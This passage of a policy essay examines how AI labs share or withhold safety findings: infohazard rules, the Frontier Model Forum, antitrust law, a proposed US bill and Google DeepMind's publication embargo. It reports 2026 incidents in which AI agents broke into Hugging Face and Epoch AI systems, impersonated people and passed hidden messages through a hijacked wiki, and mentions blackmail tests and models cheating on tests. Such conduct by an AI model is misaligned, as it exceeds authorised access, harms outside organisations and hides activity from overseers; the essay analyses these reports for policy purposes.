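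Some of the permitted uses are broad. Members may use what they learn to inform "safety-specific model development practices", which include generating training data to close known safety gaps. Training data that makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests also makes it more pleasant to use. Companies could disagree in good faith about this, with one regarding it as safety work and the one that supplied the finding regarding it as a breach.

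### What members have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these had helped companies make their systems safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance on dual-use prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that could come from a student or an attacker.

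The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other developers of the most capable models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article on the legal website Just Security, explains that this matters because neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any start-up belongs to the Forum. As of May 2026, the Forum still said it was working towards expansion.

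The Forum also wants to distribute tools that would help many developers but are too sensitive to publish. These probably include test questions about dangerous biology. The Forum would then need its own infohazard policy, since it would have to decide which developers to trust with the questions.

All of this evidence comes from the Forum, which its members fund. The update shows that the channel exists and that somebody has used it, but not how much it has achieved. It doesn't give the number of reports, identify any flaw that a company fixed after a warning, or specify whether all six members contributed or only one or two. The Forum could safely publish totals, such as how many vulnerabilities members reported in a year, how many other members had the same flaw, and how long the typical fix took.

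### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before anything goes wrong | After an event that meets a set definition | Immediately, while the event is under way |
| Who tells whom | Developers, researchers and governments tell each other | A company tells an authority | The affected company works with whoever can help |
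| Why | To learn and prevent harm | To let the authority oversee the industry | To contain the damage and recover |
| Usually compulsory? | No | Yes | Depends on the event |

Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) tries to open a locked folder during a test and fails. If the developer tells other labs which trick the agent tried, that is information sharing. If the agent later gets into another company's server, the developer has to shut the agent down and help the victim, which is incident response. The developer may also have a legal duty to notify an authority, which is incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum said in a slide presentation two days after the brief that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

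An infohazard policy needs different access rules for each of the three. A small group can share a jailbreak slowly and carefully, but a company whose agent is inside somebody else's computers can't wait for every member of a secret project to approve before it warns the victim. A lab with a deliberately slow process like Conjecture's would need an exception for emergencies.

The Forum argues that sharing a finding should never trigger a duty to report it, because companies would share less if it did. It also wants companies to report near misses through voluntary channels. Both suggestions would benefit its members by giving them fewer legal duties. The worry about discouraging sharing is reasonable, but under the Forum's rule, six companies could know about a serious event while no authority did. A law can avoid both problems by tying the reporting duty to the event. A company would then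 have to report a break-in whether or not it had told its rivals, and telling them would create no extra obligation.

### Competition law

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. A company can lose an antitrust lawsuit even if its motives were good.

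The antitrust risk depends on what the labs discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that exchanging technical details of an attack or a weakness resembles sharing cybersecurity information, which regulators have accepted for years. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is much closer to an agreement to limit output. Warning a rival about the crossword flaw would therefore be fairly safe, but agreeing with the rival to delay both companies' next products would be risky.

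An article in Just Security gives several reasons why companies are cautious even about the safer kind of sharing. Whether sharing is legal depends on the facts of each case, so a researcher who wants to call someone at another company needs a lawyer's review first, and busy researchers may not bother. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Companies can ask the agencies to assess a plan in advance, but the answer often takes months. The article's writers helped shape a bill on this subject, so they have a stake in the argument, though they acknowledge that rivalry also keeps the companies apart.

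Officials have been less worried about antitrust law. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out smaller ones. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any leading lab that had a concern, and his department was considering new guidance.

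In 2014, US antitrust agencies announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. That statement didn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law that explicitly protected such sharing. The law covers traditional cybersecurity, so it gives little protection to a lab that wants to share a finding that its model can assist with biological weapons.

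In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, from both parties, proposed a similar law for AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information in good faith about six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in ways that threaten national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
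- disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of these risks
- unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of those countries

To claim protection, a company would have to prove that it acted for the "exclusive purpose" of security, which the bill defines to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. It would also have to use what it received for security purposes and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. A written infohazard policy with access lists and limits on use would be good evidence of such controls, so the bill would give large companies a legal reason to have one.

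Companies could also agree to delay training or releasing a model if they told the Justice Department beforehand. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, but could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies meant well. The bill's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), says companies must give notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and similar limits, so two labs could share a newly found jailbreak immediately without notifying the department.

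The bill would do little to help labs share the findings Conjecture worries about most. A faster training method invented by people is on the list only if it contributes to one of the six risks, and two companies would struggle to show that sharing it had no substantial commercial purpose.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) announced that Google had endorsed the bill. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and that OpenAI thought they needed no antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, also reported that lawmakers had folded the bill into an annual defence bill. The bill is not known to have become law.

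The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists in November about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help. One cited a Supreme Court case in which professional engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure and lost. On that reading, a court might not be allowed to weigh public safety against a loss of competition at all.

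Opponents of an exemption are mostly thinking of coordinated slowdowns, while supporters often give examples of shared warnings, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. For warnings alone, clear guidance would probably satisfy most company lawyers. It would not protect anyone from a private lawsuit, though a court might find it persuasive. Coordinated slowdowns are harder to fit within existing law, so the case for legislation is stronger for them.

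Labs face legal obstacles besides competition law. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director also asked Congress for clarity on export controls and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to government agencies.

### Sharing information about copied models

The companies' best-documented attempt at cooperation concerns distillation, training one model on another's answers. Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but a rival can do it without permission by sending a model huge numbers of questions through many accounts. The copy gains much of the original's ability but not its safeguards.

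In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that Chinese developers were copying their models. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

A group that spreads its questions across three companies may look like an ordinary customer to each of them, because each sees only part of the campaign. The companies have a better chance of recognising the group if they compare account details, network addresses and patterns of use.

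But the cooperation has been narrow. Just Security quotes Meserole telling Congress that members took "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it because of the same concerns. They could apparently tell each other what a suspicious account looked like, but not plan together to limit access to a new model. Limiting access would make the model harder to copy, but a joint plan could look like competitors agreeing to restrict supply.

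This cooperation is an easy test of trust because all three companies lose money when someone copies their models, so none has to choose between its own interests and everyone's safety. It shows that they can share sensitive information through the channel, but it is weak evidence about whether a company would use the channel to warn rivals of a danger that cost it no money.

### How the labs handled the incidents of 2026

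The incidents in which AI agents entered outside computer systems were a harder test, because disclosing them embarrassed the company responsible. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test in July 2026. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

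OpenAI could not have warned anyone at that point because it apparently didn't know that its agents had attacked an outside company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), it seems to have learned this only when Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which OpenAI then connected with one it had found in its own systems. An agreement between labs can't help with an incident that the responsible lab hasn't noticed.

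OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of its willingness to share. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that by 24 July executives at other AI companies were publicly demanding details. OpenAI answered that it would publish a technical report "for everyone" after a review. It posted updates on its blog, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, and released the report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour and would publish their own findings.

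Six weeks is quick for a thorough investigation, but other labs were running similar tests in the meantime. A two-page private warning explaining how the agents got out would have been useful to them long before the full report. OpenAI may have sent one. The executives' public demands suggest that at least some companies hadn't received enough information, but those companies may not all belong to the Forum.

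In another case, which looks worse for OpenAI, its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at one point imitating an administrator's account. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the incident became public in early September and that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months. If so, other developers lost the chance to check whether their own agents were communicating in the same way.

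More disclosures followed the attack on Hugging Face. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). In October, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff during another company's test. Epoch AI disclosed this in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The public learned of both this incident and the one at Hugging Face from the organisation that was targeted.

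There is no public sign that anyone used the Frontier Model Forum's channel for these incidents. The Forum's *Publications* page listed nothing about them as of 10 September 2026, but this is weak evidence that the channel went unused, because exchanges on it are private. The incidents do fit the agreement, which covers both offensive cyberattacks and models that act autonomously.

Even a well-used channel would have missed the organisations that most needed a warning, because Hugging Face and Epoch AI are not members. The agreement gave OpenAI no way to reach Hugging Face, and would have given nobody a way to reach Epoch AI. Labs that test agents with hacking skills need a way to contact any organisation their agents might reach, with a named person on call and permission to speak before lawyers have reviewed every detail. This is part of incident response, and a list of trusted competitors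 can't replace it.

### Sharing between government institutes

Government AI institutes also share findings with each other, but much of what they know belongs to the companies whose models they test. The UK and US institutes often test models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* considers what the two institutes should pass on to similar institutes in other countries.

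According to the paper, the main risk of oversharing is a loss of trust. If an institute leaks a company's secrets or shares them too widely, the company may stop providing anything the law doesn't require, and the institute may not know what to ask for. The institute could then be unable to do its job, whereas a lab that leaks a rival's secret loses one partner or perhaps several.

Under the proposed test, the institutes consider whether the information might be proprietary and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. If both answers are no, they should share it by default. If either is a clear yes, they should not share it with the whole network, though they might tell one trusted ally. They should judge unclear cases individually.

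Under this test, general standards for evaluating models are easy to share. Detailed evaluation methods are moderately sensitive, because a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone who wants to use them. Pre-release test results are very sensitive until the model comes out and somewhat less so afterwards, because a competitor could use them to learn what to expect. The FMF's tiers for biology tests similarly adjust access once a developer has fixed a weakness.

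The two questions are simpler than anything the labs have published, and a small institute could apply them without a committee. Neither covers the recipient's security or its need for the information, so the answer is the same for a careful institute and a careless one. The paper also warns that sharing too much could make all the institutes rely on the same methods, so that one mistake would mislead every government at once.

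An institute could reduce the risk to its relationships by asking the company's permission before passing anything on. This would work for a model's test results, but it would let the company block bad news. The paper puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies among the most sensitive material, because they could show an attacker where the companies are weak, but it says institutes could share less detailed versions. The UK institute went further in August 2026 when it told the public about the attacks during its own tests.

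## What secrecy costs open research

University groups, small companies and independent researchers don't see findings that labs share only with each other. MIRI expected to lose recruits and feedback because of its own secrecy, but much of the harm from secrecy falls on people outside the lab, who often don't know what they are missing.

Publishing a result lets outsiders check it. Suppose a lab reports that its new monitor catches 95 percent of a model's attempts to cheat on a test. If the lab publishes the test cases, an outsider may notice that the model cheated in nearly the same way every time, so the monitor only had to recognise one trick. The lab's own staff are less likely to notice this because they designed the test.

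When a lab publishes a safety method, other labs can also adopt it, and they are less likely to repeat the work. If five groups each spend four months on the same idea and it fails, they use 20 months of work to learn what one group could have told the others after four.

### When openness helps and when it adds danger

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* separately considers several kinds of openness, including about source code, scientific ideas, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. A lab can be open about some of these but not others.

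In the short run, he expected more openness to do mostly good, because once someone has worked out an algorithm, other people can use it at almost no extra cost. In the long run, the effect on progress depends on who becomes more open. A law or norm that pushed every company to publish might reduce spending on research, because companies would earn less from their ideas. A single lab that chose to publish more would not weaken its rivals' incentives in the same way, so it would probably speed up progress.

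Bostrom thought openness posed two long-run dangers, faster capability progress and closer competition between labs. Safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so extra openness would help the rest of AI research more, and safety research would fall further behind. He expected openness to speed up AI progress only modestly, though, and gave more weight to competition. If all labs have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the lead.

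His example is a lab that needs six months to build and test a way of controlling an otherwise finished system. A lab with a year's lead can stop and do the work, but if the lead is only two months, stopping means losing first place, perhaps to a lab that will skip the work. A close race also makes it harder to use any safety measure that slows the system down.

Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Some people also hope that many competing systems would keep each other in check, but Bostrom pointed out that labs building on the same published code might all reproduce the same flaw.

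He concluded that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. His case for secrecy therefore applies much more to a faster training method than to the results of a safety test. It also applies only if secrecy preserves a real lead. If researchers regularly move between labs and take their ideas with them, withholding a paper may do little except keep the idea from people outside the industry.

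### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The same paper can help both people who want to misuse it and those trying to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the factors that determine which side gains more.

The debate over withholding language models began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2. A team at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could work on defences. Researchers who released similar models borrowed their arguments from computer security. They said that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them, and that hiding a weakness doesn't make anyone safe.

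These arguments work well for software flaws. Programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. The arguments work less well for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and fully effective remedy he knew of was to replace the system with one that had no master key, which is expensive and inconvenient. Publishing how to make a virus can be worse still, because there may be no vaccine.

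The table summarises their main conditions.

| | Publishing looks better when | Withholding looks better when |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers know | They already have the finding or could easily discover it | They could use the finding but not discover it |
| How complete the finding is | Using it takes much more money and skill | It contains nearly everything an attacker needs |
| What defenders know | They haven't noticed the problem | They already know about it |
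| Whether a repair exists | A cheap repair removes the problem | No good repair exists |
| Who has to act | One developer can protect everyone | Many people must each change something |

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the security benefits of openness were probably weaker in AI than in computer security. Their conditions also suggest that the answer varies between AI findings. A jailbreak on a model that runs only on its developer's computers resembles a software flaw, if the developer can find a fix. The same jailbreak on a model anyone can download is closer to the master key, because the developer can't change the copies people already have.

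Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a popular argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what the whole field should decide. This partly conflicts with the earlier advice to estimate how soon others will find a result. A lab that assumes others will publish judges its own influence more realistically, but if ten labs all reason this way, they may publish something that all ten would have preferred to keep quiet. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule works best when labs have some reason to expect others to follow it.

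The framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing. It also leaves out capability acceleration, so a lab can't use the framework alone to decide what to do with a faster training method.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Neither of these arguments supports withholding a paper because it would embarrass the lab. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was reluctant to publish research that might embarrass it or help competitors.

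Two years earlier, according to Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements*, the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, a senior Google research leader, had already introduced a policy of turning AI discoveries into products before publishing papers about them.

The Financial Times based its 2025 report on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before they could publish, and that some papers had to wait six months. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar material). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds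 that DeepMind did not let staff publish some papers at all.

In Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists' examples of what DeepMind held back include research in which Google's own models did worse than others and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to publish anything that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than GPT-4. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez reports that a current researcher doubted Google would now release the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models.

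DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests. It said it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community, and that it still shared hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. Citing that total doesn't address a complaint about which papers the company withholds.

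Seven people are a small part of a large lab, and researchers whose papers get stuck in review may overestimate how important those papers are. But the scientists gave specific and broadly consistent accounts, and DeepMind's reported reply did not deny the embargo. The evidence that the restrictions exist therefore seems strong, though how often DeepMind used them to suppress unflattering results is much less certain.

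Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for scientists, called the new rules "the end of an era", according to The Next Web. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under them. Her company presumably benefits from free research. DeepMind has continued to announce scientific work, and in September 2026 it listed a map of the effects of changes to human DNA and a new weather model among its latest releases. However, the embargo reportedly targeted generative AI, so these releases are weak evidence that DeepMind relaxed it.

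### What happened after the embargo

No later change to the embargo is publicly known. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported staffing figures from Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In its data, DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures in these roles fell from about twelve to one in the second quarter of 2023 to about two to one by the third quarter of 2026.

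Zeki's researchers thought the tighter publication rules might have contributed. This is plausible, because publishing lets researchers build a reputation they can take to their next job. Bostrom made the same point in 2017, when he listed recruitment among the selfish reasons for a lab to be open.

The figures support this explanation only weakly, though. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, neither of which is known for publishing its training methods. Someone who left mainly to publish freely would be more likely to choose a university. Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including rivals' pay, valuable shares in companies about to go public, low morale and Google's position in the AI race. Several also disliked DeepMind's shift from open-ended science to improving Gemini. The publication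 rules were part of that shift, so their effect is difficult to separate from it.

In August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis handed daily control of the company to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. A new leader could keep, extend or abandon the embargo without telling the public.

In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described other companies also keeping research private that they might once have shared, which slowed the exchange of ideas between them. People who fear capability acceleration might welcome this even if the companies' motives are purely commercial, because a six-month delay on a better training method gives rivals less to copy. That reasoning doesn't apply to a paper showing that a model performs badly, since withholding it mostly deprives customers and safety researchers of a warning.

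### Whether labs hoard safety research

Some safety researchers worry that labs also keep useful safety methods to themselves. A company might do this so it can advertise its model as the safest, or to avoid bad publicity or giving regulators evidence of a problem. After Anthropic published tests in which its Claude models tried to blackmail people, some observers thought the press had punished the company for being more open than its rivals.

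People who make this argument often point to self-driving cars. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations who worked with data on crashes and near-crashes. The video interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes each. Two of the researchers labelled the ideas in the transcripts and grouped them into themes.

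The participants all saw benefits in sharing. One complained that many companies' cars kept driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. The participants thought the usual objections to sharing were manageable. Most already blurred people's faces to protect privacy, for instance, and the companies had ways to store and move less data.

Sandhaus and colleagues found two more serious barriers. One was that the data can reveal how a company works, including which situations it considers dangerous, how it builds its models, where its cars fail and who might be liable. The other was that participants regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Finding a few dangerous moments in an enormous amount of driving data is expensive, and one company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. According to Robohub's *Why companies don’t share AV crash data*, Sandhaus had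 expected the companies to have much more knowledge in common.

This comparison is useful because it is hard to see how anyone could use a near-crash record to cause a catastrophe, so fear of misuse can't explain the secrecy. People in an industry can agree that sharing would make everyone safer and still not do it. But the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and the interviews mostly represent a Western view. The study also relied on what twelve people believed about secrecy and didn't measure how much data their companies withheld.

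AI labs may have less reason to keep some safety methods secret than car companies do. Someone who buys a self-driving car wants one that won't crash, so the manufacturer can profit from knowing how to prevent crashes. A customer gains little by choosing the AI company that is least likely to cause a global disaster, because the disaster would harm every company's customers. However, many methods both benefit the customer and reduce the risk of disaster. A method that stops a model from using a customer's computers without permission saves the customer money and might also prevent something much worse.

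The most ordinary reason for leaving safety work unpublished is lack of time. Researchers have to explain internal tools, tidy their code and run extra comparisons before outsiders can use a result, and many results are small improvements that matter only to one company's systems. Even people who worry about labs hoarding safety research think such reasons probably explain most unpublished work.

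Informal staff accounts of publishing are mixed. A former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former policy researcher there said that publishing required a growing number of approvals, and that it was especially hard to publish a problem without a solution. Two Anthropic researchers, asked in 2023 and 2025, described a generally permissive approach in which teams weighed the value of a paper against the work of writing it. One of them said that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially. These are the impressions of a few people, and the two Anthropic researchers were describing their current employer.

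It matters which explanation is right because the remedies differ. A lab whose researchers lack time could let them publish short, rough notes, including notes on failures. This would not help much if managers were blocking the papers. Lack of time is also partly a choice, since a large company can afford to hire people to write up its safety research.

Dual-use findings are the hardest to judge. Researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are often find ways to make those systems more useful. A lab then has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold the work, and its managers may not know which reason they acted on.

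### Independent researchers and newcomers

Independent researchers miss findings that employees of nearby labs may hear about informally. They may spend a year on a question a lab has already answered, or study a weakness in small models that newer models no longer have. Repeating work has some value, because it makes a result available to every lab, and a second experiment with a different design may show that the first was misleading. But researchers can choose which results to repeat only if they know the results exist.

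One proposal would let independent researchers join a private research space run by one or more safety labs. They would sign nondisclosure agreements and accept limits on what they could publish. The proposal's sponsor worried that few academics might join because they want to publish, and that the contributions of those who did might not justify the added risk of a leak. The arrangement seems most useful for specific projects that need skills the labs lack.

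Secrecy can also make it harder for newcomers to think for themselves. Some biosecurity researchers have complained about this problem in the effective altruism movement. Senior people in the field disagree about which biological information is dangerous, and they can't easily explain their standards without discussing the dangerous examples. Newcomers therefore tend to accept their conclusions without learning the reasons.

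Critics say secrecy leaves newcomers with a short list of approved ideas, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. One researcher was tired of being asked which of the two they worked on. Even experienced people seemed reluctant to look for alternatives.

Secrecy can make it harder for governments to evaluate spending on protective equipment. At $500 each, powered respirators for 1 percent of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, not including storage, and would last around five years. To judge whether they are worth buying, a government needs to know what kinds of disease they are for and how well they would work. If advocates won't discuss this, officials have to take their word for it, and some may suspect that the evidence is weak.

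A grant-maker in the field agreed that this was a serious problem but thought infohazards were only one cause. Writing things up takes time, and funders also worry about publicity and their relationships with donors. These obstacles are probably easier to reduce. People could also openly discuss many less dangerous subjects, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons.

The critics suggested a written manual on infohazards, a trusted person newcomers could ask for quick advice, and a secure forum with restricted membership. The first two would suit AI safety as well. The coordinator at a lab with a policy like Conjecture's can advise staff, but a student or independent researcher with a worrying result may have nobody to ask. A manual would help even if it gave only harmless examples, because readers could learn the reasoning from them.

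### What measurements of openness leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is probably the best-known measure of openness among developers of foundation models, large models that people adapt for many purposes. It scores developers on 100 indicators, most of which concern whether a company discloses a particular fact about its main model, such as the source of its training data or the computing power it used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and in the set of companies scored.

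A high score shows that a company has disclosed facts about its products. A company can do this without publishing its research, and vice versa. For example, it could describe its training data in detail and still withhold every paper about its model's failures.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks at another kind of openness, whether developers let people download their models. It finds large differences in safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model this way.

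None of this measures how much research the labs withhold. A lab could disclose that without revealing any findings by publishing yearly figures on how many papers it reviewed, approved, delayed and rejected, the typical delay, and how many decisions were based on public safety. An independent reviewer could check a sample of the rejected papers, since a company could otherwise label commercial decisions as safety decisions.

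### Signs of self-interested secrecy

Without such figures, a reader has to judge a lab's motives from its procedures and publication pattern. Five signs suggest that a lab is restricting research mainly for safety.

1. **It has written criteria.** They have to be specific, because words such as "sensitive" or "strategic" are too vague to limit anyone.
2. **People without a commercial stake review its decisions.** They need access to the withheld work and some way to object. Advisers who see only a summary can't do much.
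3. **Restrictions expire or come up for review.** The date should depend on the danger, for example on when a developer expects to repair a flaw. A lab protecting a product might also choose a fixed delay, so an expiry date alone is weak evidence.
4. **It tells competitors about safety findings.** A lab that warns a rival about a flaw gives up an advantage. Keeping the warning private is compatible with safety, but keeping it from the company that could fix the flaw usually isn't.
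5. **It restricts flattering results as well as embarrassing ones.** A dangerous finding may make a lab look brilliant, careless or neither, so a safety rule should sometimes stop the lab from boasting.

The fifth sign is the hardest to fake for long, but outsiders can use it only if they know about withheld papers. Suppose a lab makes 100 comparisons between its model and a rival's, and its model does better in half. If the lab publishes 45 of the 50 favourable results and 20 of the 50 unfavourable ones, its model will do better in 69 percent of the published comparisons. Every published result could be accurate, and readers still couldn't detect the selection from the papers alone.

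DeepMind's reported embargo does poorly on most of these signs. DeepMind has not publicly defined "strategic" papers, and the word suggests competition more than danger. Press accounts mention approval by several staff members but no outside reviewer. The six-month limit is better than an indefinite delay, but it could simply protect a product until launch, and DeepMind reportedly rejected some papers outright. Google can share safety findings with rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, though what it has shared there is private.

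The reports that DeepMind withheld unflattering results are the strongest evidence of self-interest. It is less clear why DeepMind withheld research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, since publishing it might have helped Google. DeepMind may have wanted OpenAI to fix the weaknesses first, which would be responsible disclosure, or to avoid a public fight in which OpenAI published Gemini's weaknesses in return.

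The embargo looks mainly commercial. DeepMind came close to admitting this in its reply, which mentioned competitive interests and, in the press accounts, gave no safety reason for the delays. A company is entitled to protect its products, and doing so openly is more honest than calling a trade secret an infohazard.

The public record doesn't establish how many papers DeepMind delayed or rejected, whether the scientists' examples were typical, whether reviewers had safety reasons for some decisions, or whether anyone privately told OpenAI about the weaknesses in its models. Some of the rejected papers may just have been bad, but an outsider can't judge that without reading them.
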